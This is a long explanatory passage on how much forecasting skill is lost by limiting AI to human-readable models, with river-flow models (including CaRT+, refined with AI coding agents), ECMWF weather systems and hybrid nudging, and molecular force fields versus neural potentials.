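By 2026 the hybrids had shown that ordinary weather data contain enough information for an accurate forecast, but not which equations would extract it. Xia, an engineer at the University of Birmingham, asked whether one fixed set of equations, with parameters that don't change from day to day, could match an LSTM with the same inputs. Xia first derived three laws that any such set of equations should obey.

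Because the model conserves water, the amount in a bucket can change only through flows, and all the water that leaves one bucket for another must arrive there. A modeller can therefore correct a forecast only by changing a flow, not by adding water to the result.

The law of dissipation requires that water run downhill, or more exactly from higher to lower potential:

flow = conductance × difference in potential, with conductance never below zero

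This excludes some equations already in use. In GR4J, a well-known bucket model, a store can draw water from outside the basin, and it draws more the fuller it gets. Xia removed this option because it makes water flow against the slope and could create water without limit.

The law of aggregation deals with the variety of land inside a basin, where the behaviour of the average differs from the average behaviour. Imagine two equal patches of soil, one with 20% more water than their mean and the other with 20% less. If drainage grows with the fifth power of the water, as it does in parts of Xia's model, the two together drain 41% more than two patches at the mean would. Many local processes also start at a threshold, for example when a hollow fills and spills over. Xia adds these up over the whole basin:

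basin flow = ∫ q(v; c) dF(c)

Here v is a condition that the patches share, such as wetness, q is the flow from a patch whose threshold is c, and F describes how the thresholds vary across the basin. Two basins that hold the same total water can respond differently if one has just dried out and the other has just filled. In the law, a few extra variables can represent this effect of past weather.

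Under these laws, one can refine a model in four ways: split a bucket, add a connection, change the formula for a flow, or let the weather or a memory variable raise and lower a flow's coefficients. Xia started with CaRT, a simple model with 11 parameters per basin, and had two AI coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, follow instructions to refine it in a loop.

Each turn of the loop began with a pattern in the errors. In snowy US basins, for example, the model's spring melt shifted too much when the air was warm. Hydrologists know that sunshine strengthens faster than air temperature rises in spring, so temperature alone exaggerates the effect of a warm spell. The inputs did not include sunshine, but they did include potential evaporation, the amount the air could take up from wet ground, which rises with it. The new formula was

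melt = m × (T − T0) + r × potential evaporation

When r is zero, this is the old formula, so comparing the two shows what the new term adds. The agents trained the changed model several times from different random starts and compared it with its predecessor basin by basin, using years before the final test period. Xia kept a change if it improved the overall score, or if it helped some types of basin without lowering that score.

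Once an error was diagnosed, the agents could produce a trained candidate model within hours. This let Xia try many more hypotheses, but Xia often had to use an understanding of the processes to redirect the agents. Every process in the final model was already in the literature, some of it from the 1930s. AI helped by assembling and testing known ideas faster, which matters for whether the capability lost by limiting AI to models people understand will grow as AI improves.

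The result, CaRT+, has 35 parameters per basin, seven constants shared by all basins in a dataset, and fourteen variables that it updates every day. Eleven of the variables are stores of water. The other three are memory variables that track hillslope wetness, near-surface wetness, and vegetation activity.

Two of the additions match what Feng and colleagues had suspected from their dynamic parameters. In CaRT+, evaporation demand follows the vegetation, which lags behind the temperature, and high groundwater connects more of the land to the river. Xia measured the contribution of each group of changes by retraining the model without it. In the US, the changes to evaporation contributed most, accounting for 0.015 of the total gain of 0.031 over CaRT. In Britain, the changes to fast flow contributed most, accounting for 0.006 of 0.015. The melt term barely changed either median, though it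 helped a little in dry US basins.

Some repairs matter for only a few rivers. Costa Beck, a spring-fed stream in England, carries more water than falls on its basin because groundwater flows in from outside the basin. CaRT+ scores 0.33 there with the equations for exchange across the basin boundary and −4.2 without them. A hydrologist can see which equations made the difference and why.

### Where the 35 parameters come from

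CaRT+ also gets its parameters from a neural network, which is trained through the model's equations in a similar way. The network takes in 21 attributes of a British basin, or 27 of an American or Australian one, and returns the 35 parameters, each confined to a range. Nobody can explain its roughly 40,000 weights one by one, but it runs once per basin and never receives the daily weather.

That rules out the single-bucket trick, which needs a new k every day. The 35 parameters were set using data from earlier years, and the final test covers nine years, or 3,287 daily flows per basin. Any skill in predicting how flow varies from day to day must therefore come from the equations. For a river with a gauge, the developer can write down the 35 numbers and discard the network, so the delivered product contains no opaque part and complies with the restriction.

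For a river without a gauge, somebody has to run the network to get the model's parameters. The delivered product therefore includes an opaque part, although people can still inspect the parameters before using them. A hydrologist can object to a soil capacity of 1,500 mm for a thin mountain soil, for example. Xia writes that the parameters still need to be checked against independent estimates, and that comparisons with measured soil moisture, groundwater and evaporation are also still needed. So far the evidence for CaRT+ comes from river flow alone.

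A bucket model can also stop being readable as people extend it. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues observed that a bucket model becomes more like an LSTM as it grows, particularly if its drains open and close according to the context. CaRT+ does move toward an LSTM, since its memory variables adjust four of its flow coefficients from day to day, much as gates would. But people wrote these gates, and each has a name and a fixed direction of effect. Wetter hillslopes, for instance, can only connect more land to the river. CaRT+ is harder to follow than HBV, but a person can still say what each part stands for.

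### The loss in Britain, the US and Australia

Xia trained every model on data from 1989–2008 and tested it on data from 2011–2019. Xia compared CaRT+ with two kinds of LSTM, an HBV with static parameters from a network, and a rebuilt version of the sixteen-copy hybrid. The Australian basins were not used to design CaRT+. The table shows median NSE for rivers with gauges, with the better LSTM in each row and HBV as the older baseline.

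| | HBV | Sixteen-copy hybrid | CaRT+ | Better LSTM | Share of the gain CaRT+ lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Single models** | | | | | |
| Britain (602 basins) | 0.825 | 0.832 | 0.863 | 0.869 | 14% |
| US (593) | 0.690 | 0.713 | 0.765 | 0.754 | −17% |
| Australia (505) | 0.707 | 0.748 | 0.778 | 0.762 | −29% |
| **Averages of three training runs** | | | | | |
| Britain | 0.827 | 0.837 | 0.866 | 0.879 | 25% |
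| US | 0.694 | 0.719 | 0.774 | 0.781 | 8% |
| Australia | 0.708 | 0.759 | 0.784 | 0.788 | 5% |

As a single model, CaRT+ roughly matches the LSTMs in Britain and beats them in the US and Australia. The Australian result is the most convincing because Xia could not have fitted the structure to those rivers, which are also much drier than the British and American ones.

Forecasters can also train the same LSTM three times from different random starts and average the results. In the median basin in Britain and the US, the averaged LSTM outperforms three averaged CaRT+ models by between 0.003 and 0.012. Averaging partly cancels the errors of runs that disagree, and the LSTM runs disagree about four times as much as the CaRT+ runs. Using one readable model instead of the averaged LSTM loses about 30% of the gain in Britain, 18% in the US and 12% in Australia.

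The share of the gain that a hybrid loses depends heavily on the baseline. The two British studies used different years and different hybrids, but found nearly the same scores for their LSTMs (0.87 and 0.869) and their hybrids (0.84 and 0.832). The hybrid lost 27% of the gain in one study and 84% in the other, almost entirely because the old model scored 0.76 for Acuña Espinoza and colleagues and 0.825 for Xia. The absolute gap between CaRT+ and the single British LSTM, 0.006, is probably more useful than the share, and few people who depend on a forecast would notice it.

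The delay was more substantial, at about seven years. LSTMs trained on many basins outperformed bucket models in 2018 and 2019, and a single readable model caught up in November 2026. No readable model has yet caught up with averaged LSTMs, so that delay is still growing.

Two features of the comparison favour CaRT+. Xia built and trained the competing models as well as the new one, though the settings for one LSTM came from an earlier benchmark and Xia tuned the other. More importantly, every model received only precipitation, temperature and potential evaporation as daily weather. This restriction is the right way to test whether the equations extract all the information in those inputs, but an LSTM developer would not accept it in practice. Feng and colleagues also gave their LSTM solar radiation, vapour pressure and day length, which HBV has no equations to use. For each new input to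 a readable model, a person or an AI agent has to write down what the input does.

### Ungauged rivers, floods and shorter time steps

Most rivers have no gauge, so forecasting their flow depends on parameters inferred from similar basins. To test this, Xia withheld a tenth of the basins from training. In the 64 withheld British basins with usable data, CaRT+ and the LSTMs showed no clear difference. In the 68 American ones, CaRT+ had a median NSE of 0.674, against 0.722 for the better LSTM and 0.632 for HBV, so it lost 53% of the LSTM's gain over HBV. In the 56 Australian ones, CaRT+ scored 0.614, barely above HBV's 0.609, and lost 94% of the gain.

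The worst failures were in dry basins where most of the rain never reaches the gauge. At Castle Creek in South Dakota, water drains into porous rock. The basin's attributes do not show this, so the network set parameters that gave too little water loss. Because CaRT+ conserves water, it sent the surplus down the river. It forecast 2.7 times the true volume, compared with 1.5 times for the LSTM.

Another part of the problem is that the network produces only one set of parameters for a basin, even when the basin's attributes fit several kinds. Xia varied the attributes at random, ran CaRT+ 32 times and averaged the flows. The median for ungauged basins then rose to 0.704 in the US and 0.708 in Australia, about level with the LSTMs. This result partly serves to diagnose the problem, since Xia tried several amounts of variation on the test basins, and a forecaster would have to choose the amount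 in advance. The method also requires averaging many copies again, but these copies share one structure, and the spread between them clearly represents uncertainty about the basin.

Errors at the highest flows matter more to the public than a median score, and all the models underestimated those flows. In Britain the shortfall was 10.9% for the sixteen-copy hybrid, 10.3% for CaRT+ and 7.6% for the better LSTM. In the US it was 11.0% for the hybrid, 6.9% for CaRT+, and 5.7% and 8.2% for the two LSTMs. Readable equations therefore increased the shortfall in flood volume by a few percentage points in Britain and perhaps not at all in the US. These figures cover the highest flows over nine years, and a flood larger than any in the training data would be a harder test. The equations have one advantage there, because the flow from a bucket keeps rising as more water enters it, whereas a standard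 LSTM's output can't exceed a limit set by its final layer of weights during training.

Drought was harder for the readable models. In the driest Australian years, HBV predicted about two and a half times the actual flow. CaRT+ overpredicted by 17%, which was less than one of the LSTMs but more than the other, which overpredicted by 7%.

All of these models forecast daily flow, which is too coarse for small basins that flood and subside within hours. A hybrid would need retraining to use hourly steps because, as Feng and colleagues explain, its network learns relations that depend on the length of the step. CaRT+ might also need new equations. The law of dissipation assumes that water has negligible momentum, which is reasonable over a day, but at hourly steps the model may need a variable for the momentum of flow in a channel.

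## Weather: physical equations, learned forecasts and mixtures of the two

A river model takes the weather as an input. Forecasting the weather is a much larger problem, but its basic equations are well understood, and weather services have solved them on computers since the 1950s. In the last few years, neural networks have outperformed models based on those equations on many measures. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) now runs a physical model and a learned one side by side.

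### How a physics-based forecast works

ECMWF's physical model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), covers the globe with columns of air about 9 km apart and cuts each column into 137 layers, which makes nearly a billion cells. Each cell has a temperature, a wind and a humidity. The model moves forward 450 seconds at a time, so a ten-day forecast takes 1,920 steps. In outline, each step is

new value = old value + 450 seconds × (effect of large-scale motion + effect of small-scale processes)

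The model calculates the effect of large-scale motion from the laws of physics: Newton's second law applied to a fluid, and the conservation of mass, energy and water. If a wind of 10 metres per second blows from a region 100 km away that is 1 °C warmer, the air moves 4.5 km during a 450-second step and the cell warms by 0.045 °C.

The updraught in a thunderstorm is often narrower than a cell, so the IFS can't compute it this way. It uses approximate formulas instead, and these have parameters. One is the entrainment rate, which controls how much of the surrounding air a rising plume mixes in. In the simplest version, a plume starts out moister than its surroundings, and after it has climbed z kilometres

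remaining excess = initial excess × e^(−εz)

where ε is the entrainment rate. With ε at 0.1 per km, the plume keeps 61% of its excess moisture after 5 km. With ε at 0.2 it keeps 37%, and the storm is likely to be weaker.

The model also needs a starting state, and no instrument measures every cell. Forecasters correct the model's latest short forecast with new observations, weighting the forecast and the observations by their reliability. If the forecast for a cell was 14 °C and an equally reliable thermometer reads 16 °C, the estimate is 15 °C. Small errors in this estimate grow quickly, so ECMWF also runs the model about 50 times from slightly different starting states. The spread of this ensemble indicates how uncertain the forecast is.

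Under the restriction, an AI could fit ε and similar parameters once, but could not change the equations. It could also propose the starting state, since that is an input. *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, gives the example of a generative model that fills in a plausible state of the atmosphere around sparse observations. People can check the proposed state where there are instruments, but not over the stretches of ocean that have few.

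### ECMWF's learned forecast

ECMWF's Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) uses a neural network instead of equations of motion. The network takes in the current state of the atmosphere and the state six hours ago, and predicts the state six hours ahead. It then takes its own output as input, and 40 of these six-hour steps make a ten-day forecast.

According to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025), the network first learned to predict six hours ahead using the years 1979–2022 from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. It then trained on its own predictions, up to three days ahead, starting from the states ECMWF had produced for its daily forecasts since 2016. Training took about three days, and a ten-day forecast takes two and a half minutes on one graphics processor.

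An early version of the network had no built-in physical limits, so it forecast negative amounts of rain, and sometimes more rain from convection (showers and thunderstorms) than in total. Moldovan and colleagues added a last layer that turns negative rain into zero and calculates convective rain as a fraction of the total. This also made the rain forecasts more accurate. People can understand these limits, but everything before the last layer is still opaque.

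The single AIFS forecast became operational in February 2025 and the ensemble that July. ECMWF (2025) announced that the ensemble beat physics-based models on many measures, including surface temperature, by up to 20%. It also ran more than ten times as fast as the IFS and used about a thousandth of the energy. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports AIFS errors 5–15% below those of the IFS for most variables, up to 15 days ahead. For rain, the advantage gives up to a day of extra warning.

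The physical model, the IFS, also improved at the end of 2024, when upgrades gave it its largest gain in skill in over a decade and cut its ensemble's errors in surface temperature and wind by 10%. That reduction is about as large as the AIFS's typical lead, but the IFS rarely improves this fast.

### Where the physical model still leads

*AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (Kocsis and Baran, 2026) compared the AIFS and IFS ensembles at 9,246 weather stations in the autumn of 2025. The AIFS wind forecasts scored about 4% worse than the IFS forecasts at every range from one to 15 days. The AIFS works on a grid of about 30 km, compared with 9 km for the IFS, which probably explains much of its trouble with surface wind.

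Both scored worse than a forecast made from nothing but the station's 50 most recent readings. Kocsis and Baran then corrected each ensemble with a simple formula:

typical wind = a + b² × ensemble average

uncertainty = c² + d² × ensemble variance

They fitted the four parameters separately for each station and forecast range, using the previous 60 days. The corrected forecasts of both systems were more accurate than predictions based on the station's recent record for up to 11 days ahead. After correction, the IFS was significantly more accurate than AIFS only on the first four days and the last. For wind at a particular station, correcting the forecast with four parameters that anyone can interpret mattered more than the choice between the physical model and the opaque one.

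AIFS also depends on the IFS for its starting state, an estimate of the atmosphere. ECMWF upgraded both on 12 May 2026, and Clare, Hahner and colleagues explain in *Implementation of AIFS v2* why the two systems had to be upgraded together. When the old AIFS used starting states from the new IFS, its surface temperature errors rose by up to 20%. The new states were meant to be more accurate, but they differed from those in its training data. Retraining on a few months of the new states removed the problem almost everywhere except the Arctic. The new AIFS also forecasts ocean waves, with wave height errors about 10% lower than those of the new IFS.

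Beucler and colleagues argue that AI has changed what physical models are needed for but hasn't made them unnecessary, because they help produce the training data, the starting states and the standards that learned forecasts have to meet. A weather service that gave up its physical model would therefore put its learned one at risk. This dependence doesn't reduce the capability lost under the restriction, because a service that refuses to use AIFS still gives up the better forecast.

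### The 2026 hurricane season

The learned model AIFS predicts the tracks of tropical cyclones much better than the IFS but makes the storms too weak. Not all learned models seem to have this problem. In *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026), a hurricane researcher says that Google DeepMind's cyclone model was already among the best for both track and strength by the end of the 2025 Atlantic season.

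In September 2026 the meteorologist Michael Lowry compared hurricane track forecasts for the season so far (*The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, 2026). DeepMind's model was more accurate than all other publicly available models in the Atlantic and in the eastern and central Pacific. It was also more accurate than the US National Hurricane Center's official track forecasts in both oceans, even though the Center's forecasters had been consulting the model since 2025.

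In early October, conventional models at first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana. DeepMind's model pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start, and the storm came ashore there, near Destin, as a Category 2 hurricane. One storm is weak evidence, but it shows why average track error matters. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that the model provides up to an extra day of warning. The company has released the model openly, so a government that kept to models that people understand would be turning down a better forecast that is free. Not every learned model is this good, as Lowry warned after Isaias in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (2026).

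### Tuning the physical parameters

The most readable way to use AI in a weather model is to have it choose values for parameters like ε. The Climate Modeling Alliance (CliMA), which is building a new climate model, does this with ensemble Kalman inversion. This method runs the model many times with different parameter values, compares the results with observations such as satellite measurements of cloud cover, and adjusts the values to reduce the mismatch. Suppose runs with ε at 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 produce cloud cover of 66%, 62% and 58%, and satellites observe 60%. The next runs would centre on about 0.11. The method needs only the model's outputs, so it also works on old code that doesn't compute derivatives.

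A model tuned this way satisfies the restriction because the finished model contains only equations and numbers that people can interpret. CliMA also replaces some small-scale formulas with learned ones, and those parts would not satisfy it. It is unclear how far tuning could close the gap with the AIFS, but one ECMWF experiment suggests a limit. In *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts* (Polichtchouk, Clare and colleagues, 2026), doubling the entrainment rate made clusters of thunderstorms more realistic but made the large-scale forecast worse, especially in the tropics. When no single parameter value serves both purposes, the formula itself is probably at fault, and somebody has to write a better one.

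### Steering the physical model toward an AI forecast

Spectral nudging, the main subject of that paper, keeps all the physical equations and adds one term to them. AIFS makes its forecast first. The IFS then runs as usual, but at every step the extra term pulls it toward the AIFS forecast:

rate of change = physics − (IFS value − AIFS value) / 12 hours

If the IFS is 2 °C colder than AIFS over some large region, the term warms it by a sixth of a degree per hour. Each step closes only about 1% of the gap, so the physical equations can still influence the temperature. The term acts only on temperature and the rotation of the wind, only in the lower atmosphere, and only on patterns wider than 2,000 km, so the equations still determine fronts, storms and rain.

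Polichtchouk and colleagues made daily forecasts this way for 21 months. In the tropics, nudging extended the useful range of the IFS by up to 1.5 days, and AIFS alone stayed useful for roughly another day, so the mixture lost about 40% of the learned model's gain. Outside the tropics, the mixture gained 12–18 hours and almost matched AIFS. The number of very bad six-day forecasts for Europe, North America and East Asia fell from 32 to 17. ECMWF usually needs many years of work on the physics to achieve gains of this size.

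A second study, *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging* (Polichtchouk, Lang and colleagues, 2026), compared ensembles that all began from the same starting states:

| | IFS | Nudged IFS | AIFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra range for upper-air forecasts in the tropics | – | up to about 2 days | up to about 2 days |
| Extra warning from cyclone tracks | – | 12–24 hours | 12–36 hours |
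| Shortfall in a cyclone's strongest wind | 10–15 knots | 10–15 knots | 23–30 knots |
| Surface wind, northern hemisphere | second | best | worst |
| Surface temperature, northern hemisphere | worst | second | best by far |

The nudged ensemble takes the large-scale skill of AIFS and keeps the finer detail of the IFS, for about 9% more computing.

Nudging fails a strict reading of the restriction, even though the AIFS forecast is an input to physical equations. The case for allowing opaque inputs is that a human-written program tests them before anyone relies on them. The IFS doesn't test the AIFS forecast but moves toward it whether the forecast is right or wrong, and the service has to run an opaque system every day. Nudging is still more open than the river models whose networks hid a forecast inside a drainage time, because people can plot the correction, see exactly where it acts, and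 switch it off.

Nudging can also hide faults in the physics. When Polichtchouk and colleagues doubled the model's entrainment rate, upper-level winds and temperatures worsened only about half as much with nudging as without it. They recommend that developers keep testing the physics on its own.

### NeuralGCM and a warmer world

NeuralGCM, from Google Research, keeps the equations for large-scale motion but replaces the formulas for clouds, rain and other small-scale processes with a neural network. The developers trained the network through the equations, much as hydrologists train networks through a river model. People understand what the network's output means, such as a heating rate in degrees per hour, but not how the network computes it, so NeuralGCM breaks the strict restriction. Readable formulas could in principle replace parts of the network, and symbolic regression has already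 found one for cloud cover.

Its forecasts are about as good as those of physical and fully learned models, or better. The usual argument for this design, though, is that physical equations should still hold when conditions change. Researchers test this by running an atmospheric model with the whole sea surface 2 °C or 4 °C warmer than it was. Nobody has observed such a world, so they compare the result with those of physical climate models, which may have errors in common.

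Chen, Leung and colleagues (2026) ran this test on NeuralGCM for 1979–2014 in *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model*. With the sea 2 °C warmer, the air near the surface warmed by 0.97 °C for each degree of sea warming, close to the 1.05 °C in the physical models' 4 °C test. With the sea 4 °C warmer, the air in NeuralGCM warmed by only 0.75 °C per degree, a total of 3 °C compared with 4.2 °C in the physical models. One likely reason is that NeuralGCM has no proper land surface. Rainfall rose by about 4% per degree, compared with 3.4% in the physical models.

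NeuralGCM did worse on wind patterns. In the physical models, the jet streams of both hemispheres moved toward the poles by 0.38 degrees of latitude per degree of warming. In NeuralGCM, the northern jet showed no significant shift, and the southern one moved 0.64 degrees toward the equator.

NeuralGCM also cooled the air high above the tropics far too much. In recent decades the surface has warmed while the stratosphere has cooled, mainly because of rising carbon dioxide and damage to the ozone layer. Neither was an input to the network. Chen and colleagues think it learned to associate a warm sea with a cold stratosphere, and so cooled the stratosphere in an experiment where only the sea temperature had changed.

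Giving the network carbon dioxide as an input creates a different problem. The concentration rises so steadily that a network can infer the date from it and memorise when each major El Niño happened. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) therefore left carbon dioxide out when comparing eight AI climate models, two of them versions of NeuralGCM. The models reproduced the climate since 1979 about as well as a conventional physical model, though some underestimated the warming. Their predictions diverged when the sea was 2 °C or 4 °C warmer, so their accuracy on the past did not show which model to trust in a warmer climate.

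Keeping the equations of motion brought no clear advantage in reproducing observed trends. Rucker, Baxter and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI Emulator*, compared NeuralGCM, which keeps those equations, with ACE2, which is fully learned, on regional changes between 1981 and 2014. ACE2 did as well or better on most temperature trends, and best of all on warming at different heights in the middle latitudes. Both AI models beat the physical models on warming high above the tropics, and both missed the rise in extreme heat in the US Southwest. But ACE2 had carbon dioxide as an input, and both models had trained on most of those years, so these results are weak evidence of how either would perform in conditions absent from its training data.

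ACE2 made errors when carbon dioxide and sea temperature stopped rising together. Beucler and colleagues describe a version trained to imitate a physical model of the atmosphere. It produced far too little warming when researchers gave it the observed sea temperatures but held carbon dioxide at its 1979 level. Another version had a simple ocean attached. After a sudden fourfold increase in carbon dioxide, its atmosphere jumped to the final, hot climate within about 90 days, long before the ocean could have warmed, which violated the conservation of energy.

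The developers largely fixed both faults without adding any equations to the network. They ran the physical model with many unrelated combinations of carbon dioxide and sea temperature, and trained a new ACE2 on the results. So an opaque model can learn to handle changed conditions if a physical model can first simulate them. But it also learns the physical model's errors, and physical models still give different estimates of how much the planet will eventually warm.

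These tests only modestly support keeping some physics in an otherwise learned model. NeuralGCM includes equations of motion, but its network still applied a coincidental pattern from recent decades to a warmer climate. The case for a fully physical model is stronger, because people can change carbon dioxide alone and trace its effect through the equations. For climate projections, then, the restriction mostly sacrifices speed. ACE2 runs about 130 times as fast as the model it imitates, but nobody can yet show that it is more accurate about the future. For next week's weather, daily checks confirm the learned model's accuracy, and forecasters who do without it lose between half a day and two and a half days of warning.

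## Molecules: learned parameters in textbook energy formulas

Chemists simulate matter atom by atom, and like weather modelers, they know the underlying equations. Quantum mechanics gives the energy of any arrangement of atoms, but computing it takes too long to simulate a protein in water. Since the 1970s, chemists have instead used a much simpler energy formula, called a classical force field, and set its parameters largely by hand. A neural network can now set those parameters or replace the formula altogether, but the restriction allows only the first use.

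### Springs, twists and charges

A simulation needs the energy to compute the force on each atom, which is the slope of the energy as that atom moves. It then moves every atom as far as it would travel in about a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second) and repeats the calculation. Simulating a microsecond of molecular motion takes about a billion steps.

Wang, Takaba and colleagues (2024), in *On the design space between molecular mechanics and machine learning force fields*, give the standard formula:

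energy = bonds + angles + torsions + van der Waals + electric

| Term | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Bond | ½ K (r − r0)² | A spring between two bonded atoms. Their distance is r, the spring's resting length is r0 and its stiffness is K. |
| Angle | ½ K (θ − θ0)² | A spring that holds the angle between two neighbouring bonds near θ0. |
| Torsion | K [1 + cos(nφ − φ0)] | The cost of twisting the molecule around a bond by an angle φ. A full turn has n energy peaks. |
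| Van der Waals | 4ε [(σ/r)^12 − (σ/r)^6] | Atoms that are not bonded attract weakly at a distance and repel strongly when they touch. Their size sets σ, and ε is the strength of the attraction. |
| Electric | C × q1 × q2 / r | Attraction or repulsion between the atoms' partial charges, q1 and q2. C is a physical constant. |

The program adds up these terms over the whole molecule. A bond between two carbon atoms might have a resting length of 1.5 ångströms (Å, ten-billionths of a metre) and a stiffness of 600. Stretching it by 0.1 Å raises the energy by ½ × 600 × 0.1², or 3 kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol). Chemists usually want errors below 1 kcal/mol, a threshold they call chemical accuracy.

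A chemist can say what each term stands for and what changing it does. Choosing the parameters is harder. A carbon in a ring and a carbon in a chain need different parameters, so chemists traditionally sort atoms into types and look up the numbers in a table. Atoms of one type share parameters even when their surroundings differ. Adding more types quickly increases the number of possible parameters. A torsion involves four atoms, so 100 types could in principle combine into 100 million torsions. Wang and colleagues estimate that one popular collection of force fields took more than 100 engineer-years.

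### A network in place of the table

*End-to-End Differentiable Molecular Mechanics Force Field Construction* (2020) introduced Espaloma, which replaces the table with a neural network. The network starts from a list of the atoms and the bonds between them. It first gives each atom a set of numbers that describe its chemical surroundings. It then combines the atoms' numbers to describe each bond (two atoms), angle (three atoms) and torsion (four atoms). Finally, it turns each description into parameters, such as K and r0.

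Developers train the network through the formula, as hydrologists do with a river model. They adjust the network so that the formula's energies and forces better match quantum calculations for many arrangements of each molecule's atoms.

Espaloma relies on some chemical features defined by experts. *Grappa* (Seute, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) drops most of them. Its network needs only each atom's element, number of neighbours, membership of small rings and partial charge. The network sets the bond, angle and torsion parameters, and the others come from an existing force field. Training takes about a day on one graphics processor.

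Neither network receives the positions of the atoms. Each runs once per molecule, before the simulation starts, so the parameters it produces stay fixed and can't contain a hidden forecast, as the daily parameters in the river hybrids did. A chemist could print out the parameters and run the simulation without the network.

### Networks that learn the energy itself

A neural potential has no such formula. The network in *MACE-OFF* (Kovács, Moore and colleagues, 2023) receives the elements and positions of the atoms but no list of bonds. The standard version describes each atom by the distances and directions of its neighbours within 5 Å, passes these descriptions between neighbours, and repeats, so information can travel up to 10 Å. It then converts each atom's description into an energy and adds up the energies. Wang and colleagues point out that quantum mechanics doesn't clearly define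 the energy of one atom inside a molecule, so even this intermediate number is hard to interpret.

Later neural potentials were trained on far more data. *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models* (2025) describes a collection of about 100 million quantum calculations, which later grew by another 40 million. *UMA* (2025) used part of it to train a family of general-purpose potentials. *SO3LR Tauri* (Kabylda, Brünig and colleagues, 2026) describes a potential trained on 148 million structures with 85 elements. This potential keeps explicit formulas for electric forces, van der Waals attraction and the repulsion between atoms that nearly collide. But its network recalculates the charges as the atoms move and supplies the rest of the energy directly, so it still breaks the restriction.

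### Energy and force errors

Seute and colleagues compared Grappa and Espaloma with older force fields on molecules held back from training. For 1,411 small molecules, the widely used force field GAFF had a typical energy error of 4.6 kcal/mol, and both networks halved this to 2.3. Force errors fell from 14.6 kcal/mol per Å with GAFF to 6.8 with Espaloma and 6.1 with Grappa. On short pieces of RNA, the older force fields predicted energies less accurately than always guessing the average would, while Grappa and Espaloma were more accurate than that.

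*Training a force field for proteins and small molecules from scratch* (Blanco-González, Schulze and colleagues, 2026) includes a neural potential in its comparison. It introduces Garnet, a force field whose network sets every parameter, including charges and van der Waals parameters. The table shows the paper's median errors on 800 molecules, converted to the units used above. OpenFF, a classical force field without a network, is the older baseline.

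| | OpenFF | Espaloma | Garnet | MACE-OFF23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in energy differences (kcal/mol) | 8.7 | 5.1 | 3.4 | 0.8 |
| Error in forces (kcal/mol per Å) | 26.4 | 12.5 | 9.5 | 1.0 |
| Share of the energy gain lost | – | 54% | 33% | – |
| Share of the force gain lost | – | 45% | 34% | – |

Garnet loses only a third of the gain, partly because OpenFF's errors are so large. Garnet's force errors are still ten times those of MACE-OFF23, and it is far from chemical accuracy. The true gap may be larger or smaller, since both Espaloma and MACE-OFF23 were trained on some of the test arrangements.

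Neural potentials now reach chemical accuracy on much harder tests. *Cross Learning between Electronic Structure Theories* (2025) reports errors of 0.8–0.9 kcal/mol for the best potentials, including UMA, on 150 badly strained shapes of three molecules, including a form of penicillin. For ordinary shapes, *MACE-POLAR-1* (2026) reports errors below 0.5 kcal/mol on most test sets.

### Errors that no parameters can fix

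Part of a force field's error is parameter error, which better parameter values would remove. The rest is structural error, which remains even with the best values because the formula has the wrong form. Training a network to set the parameters helps separate the two. On Seute and colleagues' small molecules, at least half of GAFF's energy error was parameter error, since Grappa removed it without changing the form of the terms it learned. Much of the parameter error came from the bonds. On small peptides (short chains of amino acids), learning the bond parameters alone cut the force error of an older protein force field from 11.8 to 7.4, and learning the angles and torsions as well cut it to 5.9.

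The remaining error is only an upper limit on the structural error, because a better network might produce better parameters. The improvement would probably be small, though. Blanco-González and colleagues doubled the size of Garnet's atom descriptions and, separately, added a layer to its networks, and neither change clearly helped. Wang and colleagues say that flexible parameters have not brought the standard formula within 1 kcal/mol even on its own training data.

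The spring formula's clearest structural error is in bond breaking. If the carbon bond above is stretched to twice its length, the formula gives an energy of ½ × 600 × 1.5², or 675 kcal/mol. Breaking a real carbon–carbon bond takes roughly 90 kcal/mol, and separating the atoms further takes almost no additional energy. No choice of K and r0 makes the spring's energy level off like this.

People can write formulas that do. One is the Morse potential:

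energy = D × (1 − e^(−α(r − r0)))²

This levels off at D, the energy needed to break the bond, while α controls how quickly it gets there. Reactive force fields such as ReaxFF also recalculate the strength of each bond as the atoms move. These formulas are still readable, but they take longer to compute and are harder to fit. When Blanco-González and colleagues tried the Morse potential, their training simulations became unstable. They had more success replacing the standard van der Waals term with two exponentials, which made that term only 15–20% slower to compute. Once fitting is automatic, people can test new formulas quickly.

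Opaque models also need suitable data before they can handle reactions. In the benchmark *MLIPAudit* (2025), UMA's small model scored 0.86 out of 1 on reactions, while MACE-OFF scored only 0.12. MACE-OFF was trained largely on atomic arrangements from classical simulations, in which bonds can't break.

SO3LR Tauri does much better. Kabylda and colleagues tested it on a reaction that joins two aldehydes (small carbon compounds) and requires a proton to move. It predicted an energy barrier of 5.9 kcal/mol if another aldehyde relays the proton and 41.3 if the proton moves directly. The reference values are 6.3 and 40.5, so it correctly identified the relay as the easier route. A classical force field with fixed bonds can't represent either route, so limiting AI to fitting that force field's parameters loses the entire gain on this task.

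### Speed, stability and liquids

The classical formula is much faster, and speed determines what a simulation can show. A drug may take microseconds or longer to leave a protein, so a simulation that covers only a nanosecond won't capture this, however accurate it is. Kovács and colleagues simulated a small peptide in water at 2.2 million steps a day with MACE-OFF, compared with about 150 million for a classical force field. In *Performance of universal machine-learned potentials with explicit long-range interactions in biomolecular simulations* (2025), Zaverkin, Ferraz and colleagues found that their smallest neural potential was 4 to 50 times slower than a classical force field, depending on the number of atoms.

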